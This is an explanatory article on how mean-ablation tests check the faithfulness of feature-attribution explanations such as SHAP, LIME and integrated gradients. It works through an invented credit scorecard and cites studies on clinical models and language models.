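# Ablation tests of explanations for credit and clinical models

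## What an ablation test of an explanation measures

An ablation test checks an explanation of a model's decision. The tester replaces the parts that the explanation lists as important with values meant to carry no information about the case, then measures how far the model's output falls. In a mean-ablation test, each replacement value is an average over a stated set of data. Researchers run such tests on models that score loan applicants, flag at-risk patients or generate text, because these models are too large for anyone to read the reasons for a decision directly from them.

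A US lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. One such notice might list high card utilisation, meaning that the applicant owes a large share of the total limit on her credit cards. In a hospital, a nurse might see an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with lactate as the main reason. Lactate is an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A loan officer would find the first reason plausible, and a doctor the second. But in both cases separate software worked out the reason after the model had produced its score, and the score may have depended on something else, such as the applicant's postcode or the fact that someone ordered a lactate test at three in the morning. To find out, someone has to interfere with the model and observe the effect, because reading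 the reason can't show how the model produced the score.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Reasons like these usually begin as an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector φ(f, x) that divides responsibility for a single prediction f(x) among the features. SHAP is a well-known method for computing such vectors. The lender's software then turns the largest entries into sentences.

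Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what an expert expects. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. Predictive accuracy is how closely the model's predictions match what later happened, and it is a property of the model rather than the explanation.

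An explanation can be plausible, faithful to the model, or attached to a correct decision without being the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then justifies a model's decision. Its output will sound human because it was trained to, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model reached the decision. If it doesn't, and the decision is also wrong, the explanation is only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation will take that explanation for the model's reasoning.

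An explanation can be faithful even when the model is inaccurate. Suppose a sepsis model raises its score for any patient in a bed numbered above 20, because the hospital that supplied the training data kept its sickest patients there. An attribution that puts most of the weight on bed number describes the model correctly, but doctors will reject it, and the model will fail in the next hospital. A model can also be accurate while its explanations are unfaithful. Suppose a credit model predicts defaults well, but a bug makes the software draw its reasons at random. The software then tells an applicant with no recent credit enquiries that she has too many.

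The most important distinction is between plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse in clinical papers. *INTERVenE* (2026) presents a network that predicts medical events and averages its attributions for death over 300 test patients. Severely low albumin, a well-established marker of mortality, dominates the result, and the paper describes the patterns as clinically coherent. This comparison with medical knowledge shows that the attributions are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

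*Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) treats agreement between two explanations as proof that its architecture is trustworthy. An outside attribution tool and a matrix inside the model picked out the same moments in one patient's record. But two explanations can share an error. Removing those moments and rerunning the model would show whether the risk score depends on them.

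Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because people who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. This matters for ablation tests because accuracy is measured against correct answers. If a feature misleads the model, ablating it may change the output a lot on individual cases while raising accuracy. A tester who looks only at accuracy would conclude that the model barely uses the feature, or does better without it, even though the model relies on it heavily.

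Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness, including ablation, is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for grading explanations by their degree of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always differ from it on some input. The assumptions behind ablation are easy to state.

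### The premises of the test

Write *x* for the applicant's data, *S* for the features that the explanation ranks highest, and *r* for the replacement values. The test measures

$$\Delta_S(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\text{rest}},\, r_S)$$

that is, the output on the real case minus the output when the features in *S* take their replacement values and the rest stay as they were.

An invented credit model shows the arithmetic. It sums its evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of default, and one term in the sum is 2.5 times the applicant's card utilisation. Our applicant's total is 0.25, which is a 56% chance of default. Her utilisation is 0.9 and the average applicant's is 0.3. Replacing 0.9 with 0.3 lowers the log-odds by 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, to −1.25, which is a 22% chance of default. The refusal therefore depended on utilisation, at least relative to an average applicant.

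That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The removed part carried information about the case.
2. The replacement carries none.
3. Nothing else changed.

If these premises hold, the fall in output measures how much the model relied on the removed part. The credit example already shows where they fail, and later sections test each one.

If an applicant's utilisation is exactly the average, 0.3, mean ablation doesn't change the model's output for him, even though the model gives his utilisation the same weight of 2.5 as everyone else's. The test shows no reliance on utilisation because his value carried no information beyond the average.

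A part of a model can also contain information that doesn't affect the output. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 attention heads in a cell biology network, the units that move information between positions in a sequence, by how well each one recovered known regulatory links between genes. The top-ranked heads mattered less than heads picked at random. Ablating 20 random heads lowered the network's score to 0.697, a statistically significant drop, while scrambling the attention of the five top-ranked heads left it at 0.704. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. A classifier trained on a model's internal values can find a concept there even if the model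 doesn't use it.

The second premise seems harmless for utilisation, since many people have a utilisation of 0.3. It seems worse for a yes-or-no field such as home ownership, where the average might be 0.6 but every applicant's value is 0 or 1. The same problem occurs inside networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of internal values that lie on a circle but have their mean at its centre. Such a replacement is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training, so the output reflects how the model extrapolates. Madsen and colleagues therefore make faithfulness depend on two conditions. The first, "agreement", requires the attribution to predict the change that an intervention causes, within a stated tolerance. The second, "validity", is met if the model's training covered the altered states that the test puts it in.

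The third premise can fail because utilisation is card debt divided by card limit. If the applicant's file also holds a debt of $9,000 and a limit of $10,000, setting utilisation to 0.3 makes the record contradict itself. The fall in output then combines the effect of losing one feature with the model's response to an impossible applicant. In a network, the error may be in the code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that an intervention at the wrong point in the computation can remove a different quantity from the one the researcher intended, and that accuracy already at its floor cannot fall further. It calls a head ablation "not self-certifying evidence" of a specific role and recommends controls that separate a repeatable effect from arbitrary damage.

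Testers must also choose how to measure the model's output. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes an imagined audit of a model that looks for signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. Several components that seemed important when the auditors measured probability had a negligible or even negative effect on a second measure, and the study's central claim no longer held.

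Ranking features by the fall each one causes when ablated alone also assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. They note that the field relies on this assumption but decline to endorse it. A sepsis model that reacts to lactate only when blood pressure is low violates it.

### Inputs and components

Everything so far works by changing what goes into the model or what happens inside it, and these are separate tests with separate requirements.

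Input ablation replaces features in a record, so the tester only needs to be able to run the model again on the altered record. Sarpong and Commey therefore assume nothing about the structure of the model f, which may be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or any other function that turns a record into a number. The test also works on a vendor's closed system if the vendor lets the tester submit altered records.

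Component ablation leaves the record alone and reaches inside. A component is a part of a network, such as a neuron or an attention head, and on each case it takes a value called its activation. The tester overwrites that value midway through the computation and lets the rest of the network carry on. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines mean ablation at this level as setting chosen components *v* to their average activation over a dataset *D*:

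$$\text{do}\big(v = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}[v(d)]\big)$$

The inference is the same for attention heads as for inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring from that change whether the task required the head.

The two tests measure different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), distinguishes input attribution from the study of how a network turns inputs into outputs. An applicant who asks why she was refused wants to know which inputs led to the refusal. Learning that neuron 460 was essential would not help her unless someone had also established what it responds to.

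Component ablation does not apply directly to the boosted-tree models common in credit. These models add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which assigns the applicant a number based on a series of yes-or-no questions. They have no neurons or attention heads whose activations a tester could freeze. A tester could fix one tree's output at its average, but boosting builds each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, so a single tree rarely corresponds to anything a lender would recognise as a reason.

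The method does apply to neural networks for tabular data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) ablated individual attention heads in one such network, using test datasets with a known rule such as multiplication. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed. Looking only at where each head attends would have missed this difference. A lender that switched from trees to this kind of network could run the same test on its own model, though multiplying two columns is much simpler than predicting default.

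### Dense and weight-sparse models

How easy a component test is to interpret depends a good deal on how many of the network's weights are nonzero. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one component affects another. Almost every network in use is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero. In a weight-sparse model, training has forced most of them to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and kept as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. They count mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their blocks on each input, as dense because almost all the weights in those blocks are nonzero.

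For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or subset of components, that could do the task while mean ablation froze everything else. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable overall performance. One suspected cause of the dense models' larger circuits is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are neurons. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, so a bank's or hospital's network is likely to be dense.

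### How much evidence there is for credit and clinical models

No research preprint up to December 2026 appears to report a component-level mean ablation of a deployed credit or clinical model. Medical journals or lenders' internal validation files may contain one. Most ablation evidence on such models is at the input level, and most component-level evidence comes from language models.

The nearest clinical case is a research model. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a network trained on patient records and used a second network to split its activations into more readable features. They scaled down the features that respond to a high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, or set them to zero rather than to the mean, to see whether the model would lose the link between the drug warfarin and a rising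 INR. In three of four experiments, changing these features had a larger effect than changing the average random set of the same size, but in all four the effect fell within the range that random sets produced. With only 10 to 20 random sets per experiment, the study could easily have missed a modest real effect.

The closest study on the credit side is *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024). The three researchers, at the lender Discover Financial Services, asked GPT-2 Small, an early language model, whether short invented stories described a breach of fair-lending law. They swapped activations between paired prompts and found five attention heads that played a significant role. However, the model was not scoring anyone for credit, the study used no customer data, and swapping activations in this way is not mean ablation. There was also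 little behavior to explain, because on the four prompts where the right answer was yes, the model preferred yes to no by only 0.010 to 0.164 in log-odds, or odds of at most about 1.18 to 1.

The gap exists partly because lenders have made little use of the models on which component methods were developed. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) acknowledges that using a language model directly for lending decisions "is not standard practice", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes methods that work on a model's internals as not yet widely known or implemented in real financial systems. Both papers date from mid-2025, and practice may have changed since. Even for language models, the standard of proof is in dispute. *Position* (2026), which audited ten papers on model internals, argues that researchers who make causal claims about components must disclose the assumptions behind those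 claims. A vendor who offers a component-level explanation of a credit or sepsis model would have to supply both the assumptions and the test, because the published literature contains no comparable case.

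## What each attribution method claims about the model

Because component-level evidence is scarce, someone testing a credit or clinical model will usually start from an attribution over its input features. An ablation test can refute that attribution only if the attribution's scores have a definite meaning. That meaning differs between methods, so two tools can rank the same applicant's features differently even when both calculate correctly.

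The example from here on is an invented scorecard, a credit model that adds up weighted features. Its log-odds of default are

$$f(x) = -2 + 1.2U + 0.8D + 0.5Q$$

where *U* is card utilisation, *D* is debt-to-income (the applicant's debt relative to her income) and *Q* is the number of recent credit enquiries. All three are in standard deviations from the mean, so the average applicant has zero for each, log-odds of −2 and a default probability of 0.119. The lender has turned down an applicant with *U* = 1.5, *D* = 1.0 and *Q* = 2.0. Her log-odds are −2 + 1.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.6, a probability of 0.832. If her adverse action notice has room for only two reasons, the ranking determines whether she learns about her debt or her enquiries.

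### Removing one feature

The simplest attribution is itself an ablation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write it as

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

where *N* is the full set of features and *v*(*S*) is the output when the model has the applicant's real values only for the features in *S*. This is the fall Δ defined earlier, with only one feature removed. With the average applicant as the reference input, meaning the case that supplies the replacement values, the scorecard's attributions are 1.8 for utilisation, 0.8 for debt-to-income and 1.0 for enquiries.

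An attribution of *aᵢ* means that replacing feature *i*, and nothing else, changes the output by *aᵢ*. A single-feature ablation with the same replacement value repeats this calculation, so it could only expose a software error. A tester learns more by replacing several features together, because the formula does not guarantee that their separate effects add up to the combined effect.

Covert and colleagues found that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, work by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. Some retrain the model without the feature, so they don't measure how much the original model relied on it. A retrained scorecard could make up for missing utilisation by relying more on debt-to-income, so a small loss of accuracy would show that utilisation was replaceable, but not that the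 original scorecard ignored it.

### Shapley values

Single-feature removal fails when any one of several features is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alarm if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and a patient has both. Removing either one leaves the alarm on, so both get an attribution of zero, even though they are the only reasons for the alarm.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by looking at every combination of features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies them to a model's prediction. For a model with *d* features,

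$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula describes a procedure that starts from the reference input, switches the features to their real values one at a time in a random order, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the sepsis example, switching the first feature turns the alarm on, so that feature gets all the credit. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit on average. The removal score *aᵢ* is the single term of the sum in which feature *i* comes last.

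Order makes no difference in the scorecard because its terms are added together. For a linear model with weights *wᵢ* and independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the shortcut φᵢ = *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − E[*xᵢ*]). The applicant's Shapley values are therefore 1.8, 0.8 and 1.0, the same as her removal scores. They sum to 3.6, the difference between her 1.6 and the average applicant's −2. Shapley values have this property, called local accuracy, for every model. Lundberg and Lee proved that once *v* is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

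An exact Shapley value is an average over combinations of features, so one ablation can't refute it. In the sepsis example, ablating lactate alone changes nothing, yet its Shapley value is half the alarm. A tester could refute the value by running the model on all the combinations and getting a different average. At one run per combination, that takes eight runs for three features and over a billion for thirty. Software therefore usually samples the combinations, although for tree models a version called TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly. The usual ablation test instead checks whether features with larger Shapley values cause larger falls when ablated. This doesn't follow from Lundberg and Lee's proof, though readers of an explanation tend to assume it.

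### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy of the record, and *z′* is a string of ones and zeros showing which features kept their real values. The weight π*ₓ*(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less similar to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. The software makes thousands of altered copies, scores each with the real model, selects a few features and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the attributions.

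The claim is that *g* predicts the model's output well for records close to this one. This is easy to test by making new altered copies of the record, scoring them with both models and comparing the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a highly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation even near the record, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. An attribution reported without that measurement omits the evidence that *g* is accurate near the record.

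LIME's reference input is easy to overlook. According to Covert and colleagues, the software by default divides each numerical feature into bins and replaces a removed value with one from a different bin. Suppose the scorecard's features are normally distributed and each bin holds a quarter of the population. The applicant is in the top quarter on all three features, so LIME compares her values with those from the lower three quarters, which average −0.42. A regression on the log-odds then gives about 2.31, 1.14 and 1.21. The ranking is the same as for Shapley values, but the gap between enquiries and debt-to-income is 0.07 instead of 0.20, so sampling noise could more easily reverse their order.

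The output scale is another choice. The original method fits probabilities, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that fitting log-odds instead changes what the coefficients mean. LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee found a particular weighting of the altered copies that makes the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME's weighting does not do this, so its attributions need not add up to the model's output.

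### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature, ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. For a neural network, a single backward pass computes all the slopes. The gradient needs no reference input because it measures only the effect of very small changes to the applicant's own features.

The scorecard's gradients are its weights, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Debt-to-income ranks second by gradient and enquiries third, while the Shapley ranking has these two the other way round. Both rankings are correct. An increase of one standard deviation in debt-to-income would raise her log-odds more than the same increase in enquiries. But her enquiries are twice as far from the mean as her debt-to-income, so they account for more of the gap between her log-odds and the average applicant's.

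A gradient implies that a small change δ in the feature will change the output by about δ times the gradient. A tester can check this by changing the feature slightly and rerunning the model. Mean ablation makes a large change instead. For this applicant, it would count against the gradient ranking, because ablating enquiries lowers the log-odds by 1.0 and ablating debt-to-income lowers them by only 0.8. That result would show that gradients are a poor guide to large changes, not that they were computed incorrectly.

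The gradient can also be zero for a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1. Boosted trees have this problem almost everywhere, because their output is flat between split points.

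Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose as the remedy, add up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input *x′* to the real case:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The software computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages them and multiplies the average by the feature's change along the line. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness. A tester can check the sum, and a shortfall usually means the software used too few points. Passing the check is little evidence that the individual attributions are right, because assigning the whole difference to enquiries would also pass.

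On the log-odds, integrated gradients give the scorecard the same 1.8, 0.8 and 1.0 as Shapley values, because the slopes never change. Probability is a curved function of the log-odds, and there the methods separate:

| Attribution of probability | Utilisation | Debt-to-income | Enquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.377 | 0.148 | 0.188 | 0.713 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.713 |
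| Gradients | 0.168 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.349 |

The first two rows divide the same total, the rise from 0.119 to 0.832, in slightly different ways. The difference can be much larger. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with reference input (0, 0) and real values (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, since it is the smaller one along the whole line between those points. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one of these answers over the other "somewhat subjective". An ablation test can't settle it, because removing either feature on its own takes the output from 1 to 0.

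Attributions depend on the reference input as much as on the method. Sarpong and Commey explain the output of a model that multiplies two features, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assign half the output to each feature when the reference is (0, 0), but all of it to the second feature when the reference is (1, 0), because only the second feature then changes. Likewise, comparing the refused applicant with a different group could change the order of the reasons for her refusal.

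### Two ways to treat correlated features

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof starts from a given *v*(*S*), the output when the model has only some of the features. Most models can't run with gaps in the record, so somebody has to decide what fills them. SHAP has two common answers:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

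The interventional version fills in unknown features with values from the whole population, whatever the known features are. The conditional version uses only values that occur with the known features. For someone with high utilisation, it fills in debt with values from other people with high utilisation. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the interventional and conditional versions of Shapley values can differ. Two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always identical, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs *x*₁ without using *x*₂. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The interventional version gives *x*₁ the whole 0.5. In the conditional version, learning *x*₂ first also reveals *x*₁ and raises the expected output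 from 0.5 to 1, while learning *x*₂ second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives *x*₂ 0.25, which is half the credit.

Ablating *x*₂ does not change the model's output, because the model never uses it. The test agrees with interventional Shapley values by construction, because both change an input while holding the others fixed. A vendor's conditional Shapley values can therefore fail an ablation test even when the software has calculated them correctly.

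Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. The model is a computer program, so its inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they measure affect each other in the applicant's life. Setting an input shows its effect on the output, whereas conditioning on it also brings in the effects of other inputs correlated with it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both versions of Shapley values on a logistic regression that predicts default, trained on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was inevitable because, in a model that is linear in log-odds, a feature's interventional value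 equals the fall from setting that feature to its mean, so no other ranking could have lowered the log-odds faster.

One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version creates impossible records, for instance by pairing one applicant's card debt with another's limit. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management for this reason. Covert and colleagues also argue that filling in missing values from the conditional distribution is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

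Conditional values can also reveal proxies for a feature that was left out of the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using US health survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, but its conditional value was still nonzero because it is correlated with features in the model. A regulator may want this information if it suspects that a lender's model has reconstructed an excluded characteristic, such as race, from other fields. An ablation test can't provide it, because the excluded characteristic isn't an input and so can't be ablated.

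The conditional version also did better in Chen and colleagues' genetics experiment. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The model here was only a means of learning about biology, and they conclude that the right version depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data.

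*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies a drawback in each version of Shapley values: the conditional version needs a further model of how the features are related, while the interventional version evaluates the original model off-distribution. The extra model can be slow to compute. In one genetics experiment, its calculations took six hours on a laptop, whereas fitting a different predictor that spread credit across correlated genes took seconds. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each version as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy.

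The conditional version doesn't guarantee a sensible account of the world either. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 could come from a diabetic patient who ate nothing or a healthy one who ate 100 grams. For a given reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and the Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. Martin and Haufe conclude that attributions need causal knowledge. The example also shows that an attribution can be faithful to a model without being medically true. A good model would use breakfast this way, and ablating breakfast would change its output. The attribution would mislead a doctor only if they took it to mean that carbohydrates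 protect against diabetes.

A tester needs to know whether the software computed the conditional or the interventional version, because both are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. That version became the default in their general-purpose software. TreeSHAP, the natural choice for boosted-tree credit models, can compute either the interventional version or a rough approximation of the conditional one.

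### SHAP on features inside a network

Researchers can also apply these methods to features inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active on any one input, and can rebuild the activations from that list. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used one with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small. The paper trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film-review sentence was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes.

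They then raised the activation of each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The size of the SHAP values agreed modestly with the size of these effects, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. There was almost no agreement on whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero.

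SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much better for the neural-network probe, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention. That counts against the kidney-injury study, which relied on such agreement.

SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions changed GPT-2. An attribution could therefore be exactly right about a probe and still fail to predict what GPT-2 would do, so the low correlations do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to learn whether the attributions were informative about the language model.

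Averaging may also partly explain the result on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely random. The probe's raw weights, which involve no such subtraction, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP values for single sentences and ablated the active features, the correlations with direction were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

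## How to run a mean-ablation test

The refused applicant's Shapley values and gradients disagree on whether enquiries or debt-to-income is her second reason. A mean-ablation test can compare the two rankings on the lender's own model. The steps are the same for a sepsis model or for components inside a network:

1. Fix the claim, the cases it covers and the output to measure.
2. Compute the averages on data that the test will not use.
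3. Rank the features or components.
4. Replace them with their averages in ranked order.
5. Score the change in output.
6. Repeat the run with random rankings and with the ranking reversed.
7. Report how uncertain the scores are.

Mistakes in most of these steps produce believable numbers instead of error messages, so the tester has to know how to recognize each mistake.

### Fixing the claim, the cases and the output

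"Utilisation matters" is too vague for a test to refute. A testable version would be that setting the two features given as reasons on each notice to their averages lowers the log-odds of default more than doing the same to two random features, for applicants refused last quarter. Sarpong and Commey say that every attribution study should report, among other choices, the reference input and the rule for filling in absent features.

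The tester should write down the claim before running anything. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to overwriting values inside networks, distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory experiments. In an exploratory run, the tester ablates components one at a time to find candidates. In a confirmatory run, the tester ablates many together and checks whether performance changes as the hypothesis predicts. Trying twenty pairs of features and reporting the pair whose ablation lowers performance most is still exploratory.

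A result holds for the cases tested and may not hold for others that look similar. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave models short texts about which object was in which box. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object kept 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. A lender can check for this by scoring the ablation results separately for subgroups such as applicants with thin and thick credit files.

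Filtering the cases also changes what the test can show. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) kept only the sums their language models got right, because they wanted to know how the models do arithmetic successfully. That filter would be wrong for adverse action notices, because applicants whom the model misjudged are also owed reasons.

The output can be a probability, a log-odds score, a decision or the accuracy over many cases. Decisions and accuracy are coarse measures. For example, suppose the lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.5. Ablating enquiries lowers our applicant's probability from 0.832 to 0.646, but she is still refused, so a test that recorded only the decision would show no effect.

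### Averages and rankings from separate data

The averages should come from the population named in the claim, excluding the test cases. Suppose the tester mistakenly averages over refused applicants, whose mean utilisation is one standard deviation above that of all applicants. Replacing our applicant's 1.5 with 1.0 then lowers her log-odds by 0.6 instead of 1.8, so utilisation seems to matter less than it does.

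A simple check is to ablate every feature, which should give all applicants the same output. For the scorecard, that output is a probability of 0.119. If outputs still differ, some field was not ablated, perhaps one that the software calculates from the others. If they are all the same but not 0.119, the averages were taken from the wrong group or are in the wrong units.

A mean-ablation test on sequences needs a separate average for each position. Naganna and colleagues' prompts differed in length, so the researchers aligned the prompts at the last position before averaging each neuron's activation. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) also includes a version of its test that uses the mean training value at each position. In a hospital record, the replacement for a third-day lactate reading would be the average third-day reading,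 because an average over whole stays would mix newly admitted patients with recovering ones.

A ranking meant to hold for many cases also has to be tested on cases that weren't used to produce it. Some of the highest-scoring components out of thousands will have scored well by chance, and they will do worse on new cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* chose its neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, and Naganna and colleagues used 100 prompts for each purpose. An explanation of one applicant's refusal, however, has to be tested on that same applicant.

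The tester should rank the features by attribution once and keep that order throughout the test, as *Predictive Surprise* does. Recomputing the attributions after each deletion would test a series of explanations that no applicant received. The ranking also has to account for the sign of each attribution. If an applicant's low debt counted in her favour, ablating it raises her predicted risk. A tester who ranks by absolute size will see the risk curve rise partway through and could easily misread this as evidence against the explanation.

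Finally, a ranking can be tuned to the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises rankings for the scores defined below. Such a ranking may be useful, but a high score on the same test is not independent evidence that it is faithful.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the standard scores for an explanation that names a fixed set of features *S*. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, define them as

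$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(S \text{ only})$$

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because removing the stated reasons changes the output a lot, and low on sufficiency, because the stated reasons nearly reproduce the output on their own. The name "sufficiency" is unfortunate, since the most sufficient explanation gets the lowest score.

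The applicant's notice has room for two reasons, so there are three possible notices:

| Reasons on the notice | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, enquiries | 0.231 | 0.601 | 0.690 | 0.142 |
| Utilisation, debt-to-income | 0.269 | 0.563 | 0.646 | 0.186 |
| Enquiries, debt-to-income | 0.450 | 0.382 | 0.450 | 0.382 |

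The notice based on Shapley values is best on both scores, and the one based on gradients comes second. A score means little without others to compare it with. Even the worst notice, in the last row, has a comprehensiveness of 0.382, which might look respectable by itself.

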